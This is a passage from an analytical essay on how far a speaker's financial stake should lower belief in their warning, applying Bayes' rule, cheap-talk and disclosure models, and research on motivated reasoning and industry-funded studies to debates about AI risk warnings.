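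Even the financial motives are hard to compare. Grilo pointed out that economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. For example, a founder with a 1% chance of multiplying his income by 100 and an employee who is certain to double hers have almost the same expected gain in money, at 0.99 and 1 times their present income. But the founder's expected gain in welfare is 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.05, while the employee's is ln 2, or about 0.69, roughly fifteen times as much. A small chance of becoming a billionaire may therefore be a weaker motive than it sounds. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky's financial motive is very small if he could earn a similar salary elsewhere, but the commenters disagreed about whether he could.

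Comparing the two sides can also miss an interest they share. The commenter David T observed that people on both sides have a financial motive to believe that AI is really important. Strong views about AI, in either direction, pay far better than strong views about malaria or factory farming. Mechanize and MIRI disagree about whether advanced AI will be a disaster, and their opposing interests give each a reason to find the other's mistakes. Neither has much reason to look for mistakes in the assumption that AI will soon transform the world. Their agreement on that assumption is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and a listener would do better to consult people whose income doesn't depend on it.

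Laing defended his original remark by saying that he normally disliked accusations of motivated reasoning but was happy to make them in extreme cases, such as tobacco companies, government propaganda and companies that try to accelerate AI. Bouchard replied that tobacco companies and propagandists have a documented record of deception, and that nearly every major AI company tries to make AI more capable. Dismissing them all would mean treating most AI experts as compromised. This objection is serious for Goldman's novice, who needs experts, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the answer. He can discount what they say and ask for evidence that others can check, but he shouldn't ignore them all.

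The commenters spent much of their effort guessing, without good evidence, what Yudkowsky and Soares might earn in other jobs. Readers who couldn't follow the arguments about evolution and gradient descent might have learned something from the exchange, but it mostly distracted the many forum members who could. By early February, Bouchard was complaining that only one comment had addressed the substance of the essay.

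## How far should a financial interest lower belief in a warning?

Listeners who agree that a speaker's financial interest matters still have to decide how much to discount his word. Bayes' rule, a theorem about probability published in 1763, offers a way to calculate this. It is simplest to use with odds. A person who thinks a claim 10% likely gives it odds of 1 to 9, because she sees one chance in ten that it is true and nine that it is false. When she receives new evidence, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

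odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Zenker (2012) explains in *Bayesian Argumentation* that evidence raises belief in a claim if and only if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If it is equally likely either way, belief stays the same, and if it is less likely when the claim is true, belief falls. To judge a warning from a speaker with a financial interest, a listener therefore has to ask how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not.

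### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a new technology, and a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that it is seriously dangerous. This is her prior, the belief she holds before anyone warns her. The numbers in this example are invented.

A retired engineer with no stake in the company has examined the technology. She sometimes makes mistakes, so she would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio of her warning is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. Her warning raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 8:9, so the listener should now put the probability of danger at 8/17, or about 47%.

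The company's chief executive profits from alarm because it makes his product look powerful. He would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.5, so his warning raises belief from 10% to 14%. A campaigner who warns about every new technology has a ratio of 1, so belief stays at 10%.

An employee would lose her shares if she spoke out. The probability that she would warn of a real danger is only 0.3, because most people in her position keep quiet. But she would almost never give up her shares over a danger that didn't exist, so the probability that she would warn if there were no danger is 0.01. Her warning is therefore 30 times as likely if the danger is real, which raises belief in the danger from 10% to 77%.

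| Speaker | Chance of warning if danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with no stake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% | 2% |
| Executive who profits from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Campaigner who always warns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | never silent |
| Employee who pays to warn | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 77% | 7% |

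The executive's profit motive makes his warning much weaker evidence than the engineer's. His raises belief by 4 percentage points, while the engineer's raises it by 37. A profit motive moves belief back towards the prior of 10% but not below it, even for the campaigner, whose warning provides no evidence. A listener who mistook the executive for a neutral expert and raised her belief to 47% should lower it to 14% when she learns about his shares.

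The executive's silence is much more informative than his warning. He would have stayed silent with probability 0.1 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not, so his silence has a likelihood ratio of one quarter and lowers belief to about 3%, nearly as low as the engineer's silence would. If the executive has looked into the danger and had a chance to speak, someone who ignores him whatever he does therefore loses information.

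How strongly a listener should believe the warning also depends on her prior, which the example doesn't determine. A listener who starts at 50% should go to 60% after the executive's warning, and one who starts at 1% should go to about 1.5%. They trust the executive equally but still disagree about the danger. No warning could change the mind of a listener who started at exactly zero.

A listener also has to estimate the executive's 0.9 and 0.6. One way is to consider his ability and his intentions separately. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, which models how voters respond to candidates, treats credibility as a combination of expertise (the ability to give accurate information) and trustworthiness (the intention to do so). A financial interest casts doubt on an executive's intentions but doesn't reduce his expertise.

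Suppose the executive is as good a judge as the engineer, but he may only be selling, in which case he warns whatever he has found. If the chance that he is selling is 10%, his warning should raise belief to 32%, compared with 47% for the engineer's. If it is 50%, belief should rise to only 15%. Even a small chance that he is selling greatly weakens his warning, because the engineer's warning is valuable mainly because she rarely raises false alarms. A 10% chance that the executive is selling nearly doubles the rate of false alarms, from 0.1 to 0.19.

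### Warnings that cost the speaker something

The employee's warning is a statement against interest, a claim that the speaker stands to lose something by making. American federal courts use similar reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, but if a witness is unavailable, they may admit a statement he made against his own financial or legal interest, because a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it.

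When a warning costs the speaker a lot of money, that is good evidence against strategic exaggeration, but the speaker may still be honestly mistaken. The employee may have misread a test or been swayed by years among alarmed colleagues. If 5 employees in 100 would sacrifice their shares over a danger that wasn't there, her ratio falls from 30 to 6 and her warning raises belief to only 40%, less than the engineer's does. Costly acts such as resignations from AI companies are therefore better evidence that someone believes in the danger than that the danger is real.

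Listeners also have to check whether the speaker loses overall by giving the warning. An employee who gives up shares but gains a book contract and a better job at a rival has lost less than she seems to have. It can even be unclear whether a chief executive gains or loses, since the same warning might frighten customers and impress investors.

### When a warning counts against the danger

Critics can still argue that a company's warning is evidence against the danger, but the profit motive alone doesn't support that argument. They have to claim that companies are more likely to warn when the danger is unreal than when it is real.

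The critics' case is strongest if a company's warning is evidence of safety, which is possible. A real danger brings lawsuits, regulation and frightened customers, so a company that finds one has good reason to hide it. An imaginary danger is much safer to talk about, because it will never hurt anyone and can make the product sound impressive. Suppose companies warn with probability 0.2 when the danger is real and 0.5 when it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4, and a warning lowers belief in the danger from 10% to about 4%.

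To support these numbers, critics would need cases in which people later learned whether the danger was real. They could then count how often companies with dangerous products had warned the public, and how often companies with safe products had advertised a danger. Kayser-Bril contrasts the AI companies with tobacco firms, which concealed the danger of their products. That concealment supports the 0.2 but not the 0.5, because cigarettes were dangerous. To support the 0.5, critics would need to show that companies have commonly promoted frightening stories about products that turned out to be harmless.

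Evidence from inside a company would also help. If its private risk assessments repeatedly found nothing alarming shortly before it issued public alarms, and it withheld worrying results, that would support both numbers for that company. Finding only that it exaggerated real dangers would not, because a company that always exaggerates may still warn more often when it has something to warn about. Companies can also have reasons to disclose real dangers, including the risk that a court will punish them for failing to warn, and those reasons raise the 0.2.

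Anyone who adopts these numbers must also accept that silence from the company should raise belief in the danger from 10% to about 15%, because silence would have probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it is not. A critic who treats an AI company's warnings as evidence of safety should therefore become more worried if the company stops giving them. If silence would also reassure him, he is not using the warnings as evidence.

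### Several speakers with one motive

We can multiply the ratios for several executives' warnings only if the executives are independent, meaning that once we know whether the danger is real, one executive's warning doesn't make another's any more likely. Executives who profit from the same alarm aren't independent. If they were, three warnings, each with a ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and raise belief to 27%, compared with 14% for one warning. Ten would raise it to 87%.

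Suppose there is a 50% chance that raising alarm currently pays in their industry. If it pays, every executive warns. If it doesn't, each decides independently and warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. Each executive still warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. But the probability that three executives all warn is now 0.756 if the danger is real and 0.504 if it is not. The ratio is 1.5, the same as for one warning, so belief in the danger stays at 14%.

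With ten warnings, belief falls to 11%. Ten executives judging for themselves would seldom all agree, even about a real danger, so their unanimity suggests that raising alarm is profitable. Warnings are stronger evidence when executives disagree. If two of the three executives warn and one doesn't, the listener can infer that raising alarm isn't profitable, because otherwise all three would have warned. The two warnings are then honest judgements, and belief should rise to 31%, even after allowing for the third executive's silence.

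Real incentives are more complicated than in this example, and some executives would refuse to support an alarm even if they profited from it. But the example shows why many signatures can be weak evidence when the signatories all gain in the same way. A warning from someone with a different or opposite motive adds more evidence than another from someone with the same motive. The same problem can arise without money when experts have all relied on one paper, because an error in it would mislead them all.

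### Argument screens off authority

So far the listener has had only the speakers' word. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky examines what changes when she also has their reasons. He imagines Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each making a surprising claim about rocks. If they only assert their claims, a listener will reasonably believe Barry and doubt Charles. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, Barry's fame gives him at most a minor advantage.

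Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. When it runs, the sidewalk has a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should say 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change her answer. Night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler, so knowledge of the sprinkler "screens off" knowledge of the night.

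Expert opinion works in a similar way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments tend to persuade experts. When an expert believes something, we can infer that good arguments probably exist, and from them that the claim is probably true. Once we have the arguments themselves, the expert's belief adds nothing:

P(true | argument and expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

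If the listener has the executive's complete argument and can follow it, the executive's shares stop mattering too, just as the roofer's fee stopped mattering once he had pushed in the screwdriver.

Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can stop relying on authority completely. Good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and some steps in an argument depend on intuitions that take thirty years of experience to acquire. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. A commenter on the essay added that people rarely present a full technical case and often give only a small fraction of what convinced them.

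Listeners can also overestimate their own ability to judge. Another commenter observed 17 years later that popular cranks often argue better than experts do, and that their audiences wrongly think they know enough to follow the dispute. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes finding one unorthodox theory of ancient history after another convincing. The blogger decided to nod at such arguments and refuse to change his mind. He defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning, because if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, sounding convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that an argument is true. For a listener in that position, an executive's technical paper is still mostly testimony, so the executive's motives still matter.

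### Choosing which true evidence to show

Evidence screens off a speaker's financial interest when he has shared all the evidence he considered, including any that counts against his warning. The case of the drug company that studied only one side effect shows that true results can mislead when an interested party chooses them, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate by how much.

Suppose a company can run 20 independent tests for a danger, and each gives an alarming result with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. If the company picks one test in advance and the result is alarming, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a reader who gave the danger a 10% chance should raise that to 53%. If the company instead runs all 20 and publishes only one alarming result, the evidence is much weaker. The company is almost certain to get an alarming result if the danger is real, but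 it will also get one 64% of the time if there is no danger, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ is about 0.64. The ratio drops to about 1.6, and the reader's belief should rise only to 15%.

The published test is the same in both cases, and outsiders could repeat its analysis without finding a mistake. But because the company chose which test to publish, the result is worth about as much as the executive's word alone. If the company had published all 20 results and only one was alarming, readers could have practically ruled out the danger, since a real danger would have produced about ten alarming results. So even when a company's argument is sound, its motive makes it useful to ask what else the company tested and what it found.

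*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) argues that when people expect a speaker to present the strongest possible case, weak evidence implies that the speaker has nothing stronger. It compares this with faint praise, as when someone who should know James well says only that he has very good handwriting. By this reasoning, a company that badly wants to alarm the public but can produce only a feeble test result gives the public a reason for reassurance. Belief could then fall below the prior, but the cause would be the lack of stronger evidence. A company that is not trying to alarm anyone may publish whatever it finds, so listeners can take its weak evidence more at face value.

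### Cheap talk

Economists call a claim cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an interested speaker can communicate by cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the standard example, the state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here it can stand for the size of a danger, s, which only the speaker knows. After hearing him, the listener chooses a response, a. She wants it to match the danger, while he wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, his bias. If his bias is 0.1, their losses are:

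- listener's loss = (a − s)²
- speaker's loss = (a − s − 0.1)²

An AI executive might be in this position if he wants enough alarm to impress investors but not so much that the government bans his product.

The speaker can't communicate exact numbers. If the listener believed them, the speaker would add 0.1 to each. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2, and soon the numbers would mean nothing. But he can still communicate "low" or "high", because he doesn't want her to respond to a tiny danger as if it were enormous.

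The boundary between the two words has to fall where the speaker is indifferent between them. Call it x. When the listener hears "low", she responds with the middle of the range from 0 to x, which is x/2. When she hears "high", she responds with (1 + x)/2. If the danger is exactly x, the speaker wants a response of x + 0.1, and he is indifferent only if this lies halfway between her two responses:

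x + 0.1 = (1 + 2x)/4

The solution is x = 0.3. "Low" means below 0.3, and the listener responds to it with 0.15. "High" means above 0.3, and the listener responds with 0.65. The bias here is too large for a third category, which is possible only when the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083. With a bias of b, the boundary is at 0.5 − 2b, so it reaches zero when the bias is 0.25. At that bias or above, the speaker calls every danger high and the listener learns nothing.

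"High" is a vague message that raises the listener's estimate only from its original 0.5 to 0.65, while "low" lowers it to 0.15. As with the executive's silence, a speaker who leans towards alarm is most informative when he doesn't sound alarmed. Though crude, the two messages still reduce the listener's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031.

The model assumes that the listener knows the direction and size of the speaker's bias, and that she can never check what he says. The first assumption is hard to satisfy for an AI executive, who may want investors to think the technology is overwhelming and regulators to think it is manageable.

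### Claims that the listener can verify

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, studied speakers who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Suppose a company profits from alarm and has a test score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more danger. If every such company kept its score private, the public would assume an average score of 50. Any company with a higher score would then publish it. The public would realise that the silent companies had scores below 50 and would assume 25, so companies with scores between 25 and 50 would publish too. This would continue until only a company with a score of zero had no reason to publish.

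In this model the truth comes out even though every company is greedy, because the public interprets silence in the way that suits the company least. People have to know that the evidence exists, be able to check it, and refuse to give a silent company the benefit of the doubt, but they don't have to estimate anyone's sincerity. If a company that profits from alarm says it has frightening test results but won't show them to any outsider, people should suspect that the results are less frightening than it claims.

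The reasoning is weaker when publishing the evidence would do harm or when nobody knows whether the evidence exists. A company that has found a way to break into widely used software can't responsibly post the method online, so its secrecy is poor evidence that it is bluffing. It could show the method to a few independent experts, and refusing to do even that would be more suspicious. Unraveling also doesn't solve the problem of the 20 tests if the public believes the company ran only one, because nobody will ask about the other 19.

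### How people respond to attacks on the speaker

Philosophers and psychologists have used Bayes' rule to reassess arguments that textbooks list as fallacies. In *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy*, Korb (2003) examined how far the premises of various deductive, inductive and causal fallacies support their conclusions, and found more merit in these arguments than people generally acknowledge. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, argued that arguments with the same form can be strong or weak depending on their content. On this approach, whether "he profits, so discount what he says" is a good argument depends on the likelihood ratio.

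Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, tested whether people evaluate such arguments in a Bayesian way, using the claim that something is bad because Hitler did it or favoured it. They treat this as a special case of the ad hominem, whose strength should depend on how much more likely Hitler was to favour bad things than good ones. In two experiments, they asked participants for the relevant probabilities and calculated how convincing each person should find the argument. In a third, they supplied the frequencies. The participants' ratings matched the calculations well in all three, and the researchers had not adjusted any numbers to improve the fit.

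This is good evidence that people can respond to an attack on a source in proportion to what they believe about that source, but it doesn't show that their beliefs are accurate. Someone who wrongly thinks executives invent most of the dangers they announce could reason correctly from that belief and still discount a warning far too much. Hitler's approval also differs from a financial interest, although the same arithmetic applies to both.

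People also seem to find it hard to ignore information about a speaker when a rule forbids them to use it. One theory, pragma-dialectics, treats an ad hominem as a fallacy when it breaks the rules of fair discussion, which would mean it shouldn't change anyone's belief. Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, measured how much such attacks changed belief and concluded that the theory couldn't explain their results. Participants were extremely sensitive to whether the information was relevant to the truth of the claim. Bhatai and Oaksford doubt that jurors could switch off this sensitivity when a judge tells them to disregard a witness's bad character.

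*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* reports less encouraging results from two experiments on claims made by scientists. Accusing the scientists of a conflict of interest turned people against a claim as effectively as attacking the evidence for it. The second experiment found the same pattern in a sample much more representative of the American population. Combining a personal attack with an attack on the evidence was no more effective than attacking the evidence alone. That last result makes sense, because once people know that a study is worthless, learning about the scientists' motives gives them no reason to trust it even less. But a conflict of interest should lower belief as much as a critical flaw does only if the scientists would have reported the same result whether or not it was true, and having the conflict doesn't establish that.

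## Does money change what sincere experts conclude about danger?

Two kinds of research give a listener some basis for estimating how often a speaker with a stake would raise a false alarm. Psychologists have randomly assigned people a stake in a question and measured how much their answers changed. Medical researchers have compared thousands of studies by who paid for them.

In an influential paper, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) argued that a wish can affect a sincere belief, but only within limits. Someone who wants a particular conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accepts the conclusion only if she can find enough support. Her wish influences which memories and rules she looks for. A student who hopes to do well at university, for example, may recall her successes more easily than her failures, and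 invent a theory of why her personality suits academic work. Each step seems reasonable to her, so she feels objective and doesn't notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

If Kunda is right, a financial interest should distort judgement most where the evidence is thin. A roofer who tests a beam with a screwdriver and finds it solid will struggle to convince himself that the wood is rotten. An executive who forecasts what AI will do in ten years has much more freedom, as does someone who would rather be reassured, because both can choose among many analogies and trends, and no result will contradict them soon.

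Kunda also reviewed experiments on people who wanted only to be accurate, usually because they expected to justify their judgements to others. These people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In two of the studies, this happened only if people learned before seeing the information that they would have to justify their judgements. Learning it afterwards made no difference, apparently because they had already interpreted what they read. Wanting to be accurate also doesn't help when people have no better method available, which may be true of anyone predicting the effects of a machine that nobody has built.

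### Two sides and one case file

In the 1990s Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, economists at Carnegie Mellon University, and several colleagues ran a series of mock trials. They gave students 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Each student played the motorcyclist or the driver, chosen at random, and knew that the opponent had the same pages. Before negotiating, the students predicted the award made by a judge who had read the same file. One version paid a $1 bonus for a prediction within $5,000 of the real award, according to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, lecture slides by the economist Autor (2006).

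The judge had awarded $30,560. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that, across the series, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as large as the defendants'. The students were rewarded for predicting accurately, so they had little reason to state a number they didn't believe, and the gap looks like motivated reasoning rather than strategic exaggeration.

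In a 1995 experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer varied when students learned their roles in a negotiation. Some knew their side from the start, while others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their predictions. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them late. Both groups wanted to win once the bargaining began, but the second group had read the evidence before they had a side. According to Autor's slides, the hypothesis behind the design was that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and got largely similar results.

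When critics accuse someone of believing something because it pays, it therefore matters whether the belief came before the financial incentive. The experiment gives some support to Matthew Barnett's reply that his doubts about AI risk came before his company. But the students received no new evidence after they learned their roles, whereas a founder reads new evidence for years.

Babcock and colleagues studied 49 pairs of business students in a 1997 experiment. In 26 pairs, the students read the file and predicted the award, and the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average. In the other 23 pairs, each student first read a note saying that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their case, and then listed the weaknesses in their own. The average gap in these pairs was $4,676, and 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs that didn't get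 the note.

In earlier work, merely telling students about the bias had not reduced it. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. People who accuse each other of motivated reasoning in arguments about AI may be making the same mistake.

Students who argue mock lawsuits for grades or a few dollars differ from professionals with careers at stake. But Babcock and colleagues cite their own earlier research as a sign that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators of teachers' contracts may also judge in their own favour. Stark and Milyavsky assigned 468 students from twelve American law schools to one side or the other of a simulated injury case. They say that previous research found lawyers and law students overconfident, on average, when they represent a client. Telling people to be impartial may not help much. *Role Induced Bias in Court*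 (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants investigated alleged cheating on behalf of either a university or the accused student. The researchers told everyone to be fair and objective, but the roles still biased their judgements.

### Motive or prior belief?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much of this evidence concerns motives. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted all the research on motivated reasoning without mentioning motives, arguing that people might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) raises a similar objection to research on politics. In a typical study, Democrats and Republicans read the same report, and each group finds it more convincing when it supports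 their party's position. But the two groups differ in their prior beliefs as well as in what they want to be true, so the design can't show which difference caused the disagreement.

Doubting evidence because it conflicts with a prior belief can be rational. If a thermometer shows 35°C during a snowstorm, a sensible person will suspect the thermometer, whatever weather they were hoping for. Similarly, an AI executive and a sceptical professor may read the same safety test differently because they have spent their careers looking at different systems. The executive's shares are therefore only one possible explanation for his reading.

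This objection mostly doesn't apply to the mock trials, because random assignment gave plaintiffs and defendants the same prior beliefs on average. But a role can affect judgment apart from the payoff. A student told that he is the motorcyclist may imagine the accident from the motorcycle and notice the driver's mistakes first, even if he doesn't care about winning. The success of listing weaknesses fits this explanation as well as it fits a financial motive, because the exercise redirects attention without changing the payoff. A listener has reason for caution under either explanation, since both predict skewed estimates, but the remedies differ. Taking away an executive's shares would remove his payoff, but he would still see the technology from inside the company.

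### Who pays for the research

Scientists are not assigned to tobacco companies at random, but in a 1998 paper Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California compared those with and without ties to the industry. They found 106 articles, published between 1980 and 1995, that reviewed the evidence on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After accounting for affiliation, Barnes and Bero found that neither a review's quality nor its topic, year or peer-review status explained its conclusion.

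*Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a BMJ news report, said that reviewers with industry ties were 88 times more likely to find passive smoking harmless. The 88 is a ratio of odds, which can far exceed the ratio of probabilities when one group almost always reaches the same conclusion. Reviewers with ties found passive smoking harmless 94% of the time, about seven times the 13% rate among the others. That is still a very large difference between people reading the same literature, and three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

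Passive smoking does cause disease, so these percentages are error rates, which a listener needs to apply Bayes' rule. Suppose that reviewers with tobacco ties would always have reported no harm if there had been none. Their reassurance would then have been only 31/29, or about 1.07, times as likely for a harmless product as for this harmful one, which made it almost worthless as evidence. For the other reviewers, the ratio could have been as high as 7.5.

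The figures don't show how many reviewers changed their minds because of money. The companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger. A company that hires only such scientists can produce a one-sided literature even if every author is sincere. In 1978 a polling firm advised the American industry's Tobacco Institute to develop and publicise credible medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless, and an industry following that advice would naturally approach people likely to supply it. The European Environment Agency lists funding and publishing supportive research among the industry's strategies, along with suppressing and criticising research that didn't support its position.

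Medicine has much more evidence. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues published the current edition of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which combines 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

| What Cochrane compared | Industry-sponsored relative to other studies (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
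|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harm | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favour a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do. The figure for harm bears most directly on danger but is the least informative, because only four papers measured it and its interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies might be much less likely than independent ones to report favourable results on harm, or nearly three times as likely.

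Standard checks of research quality didn't reveal the bias. The industry's studies did as well as the others on most of them, and better on blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who receives which treatment. A reader who relied on those checks would therefore have trusted the sponsored studies at least as much as the others. But as the final row shows, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often, so a reader who skipped the conclusions and read the results would have avoided some of the slant.

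Financial ties made far less difference to drug trials than to the tobacco reviews. One plausible reason, following Kunda, is that a double-blind trial with an outcome measure fixed in advance leaves a hopeful investigator little to interpret. A reviewer of scattered studies has to decide which ones to believe, and Barnes and Bero found that very few of the passive-smoking reviews did this systematically. Warnings about advanced AI are closer to such reviews than to drug trials, at least when they forecast what future systems will do.

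### How a sponsor can get the answer it wants

Sponsored drugs might do better simply because companies pay to test the drugs they expect to work. To avoid this problem, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same pairs of antidepressants or antipsychotics but had different sponsors. When the drug company Wyeth alone paid for trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, Effexor did better in 12 of 14, compared with one of three trials with other funding.

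Across all the drugs, a product appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. In Oostrom's standardised units, its advantage over the other treatments rose from 0.35 to 0.52. Sponsored trials resembled the others in length, dosage and patients, so these factors did not explain the gap. Most of the gap disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. Trials were more likely to be published if they made the sponsor's drug look good.

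Money can change what a field appears to have found even when it hasn't changed what any scientist believes. Each investigator may have run an honest trial and reported it accurately to the company, but the choice of which reports to make public then distorts the overall picture.

Sponsors can influence a study's findings before deciding whether to publish them. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists several ways, including how the study frames its question, its design, the analysis of the data and the "spin" in its conclusions. For example, Oostrom notes that the stated purpose of one Merck trial of its painkiller Vioxx was to show that it caused fewer stomach problems than the older drug naproxen. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

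Sponsors can also make a new drug look better by testing it against a weak treatment instead of the best one available. Oostrom found that companies do tend to choose worse drugs for comparison. Her estimate of 49% excludes this advantage because she compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other, but a simple count of favourable industry studies would include it.

The sponsor's influence can be hard to isolate in more recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 funded by industry and other sources (80%). The difference is in the usual direction, but all of these trials had some industry funding. They were also among the most cited in medicine, and researchers may cite a trial more often because its drug worked.

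Since 2005 the leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial in advance if they want to publish it, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result, whatever the sponsor's motives. Oostrom found a significantly smaller sponsorship effect after the rule came in, and a smaller one among registered trials than among unregistered ones. Other transparency norms changed in the same years, so the rule may not explain the whole decline.

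### Sponsors who want alarm

Most of the sponsors in these studies wanted reassuring findings. Tobacco companies wanted smoke to look harmless, and drug companies wanted their products to look safe and effective. Critics who say that AI companies exaggerate danger are accusing them of wanting the opposite, and none of the companies in the funding studies tried to make their own products look frightening.

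The mock trials fill part of this gap. Plaintiffs, who played an injured motorcyclist, received more money if the judge took a graver view of the damages, so they had a stake in alarm, while defendants, who played the driver, had a stake in reassurance. The two sides' predictions diverged in line with those interests, and having a stake in alarm did not protect the plaintiffs from bias. But Babcock and colleagues measured the difference between the two sides, so their result doesn't show whether a stake in alarm distorts judgement as much as a stake in reassurance.

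Oostrom's trials are also relevant, because a company that funds a comparison gains if its rival's drug does badly. The sponsorship effect was larger when she compared only industry-funded trials, in which rival companies had tested the same drugs. In those comparisons, funding made a rival's drug look worse as well as making the sponsor's own look better. But a company that disparages a competitor's drug doesn't have to worry about frightening its own customers.

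A company that did want alarm could use the same methods as a drug company. It could test whether its AI model can ever be pushed into deceiving a user, rather than how often the model does so in ordinary work. It could compare amateurs who have the model with amateurs who have nothing, though it would be fairer to give the second group a search engine. It could publish the most disturbing of many runs. None of this requires false data or an insincere scientist, and a company that wanted reassurance could make the opposite choices.

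The direction of the effect is easier to generalize to other fields than its size. The 94% comes from an industry with an overwhelming interest in one answer, and the 1.27 comes from a field with regulators and standard outcomes. Even within medicine, *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* says that less is known about how industry money affects laboratory research than about how it affects clinical trials, though it finds the available information "not reassuring". Applying either number to warnings from AI companies would be guesswork. Still, the studies make it unreasonable to assume that sincere experts are immune, or to accept an executive's warning without any discount because he obviously means it.

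### What disclosure does

People often propose disclosure as the remedy, assuming that listeners who know about a speaker's interest can allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in their 2005 paper *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely gave each of them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

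Advisers paid for accuracy suggested a little over $16 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when their interest was secret and about $24 when the estimators knew of it. The estimators discounted the advice when the interest was disclosed, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so their estimates were higher and less accurate than when the interest was secret.

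Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate, like the speaker in the cheap-talk model. He may also feel freer to mislead people who have had fair warning. Because the first explanation is strategic exaggeration, this experiment is weaker evidence about experts who believe their own advice than the mock trials are. Its participants were also strangers who met once and had no reputation to protect.

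Later work has complicated the result. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led more of them to avoid it. Disclosure helped because these advisers could refuse the conflict, whereas those in the coin experiment were stuck with their incentives. An AI researcher can turn down shares or a consulting fee to have nothing to declare, but a founder can't easily do that.

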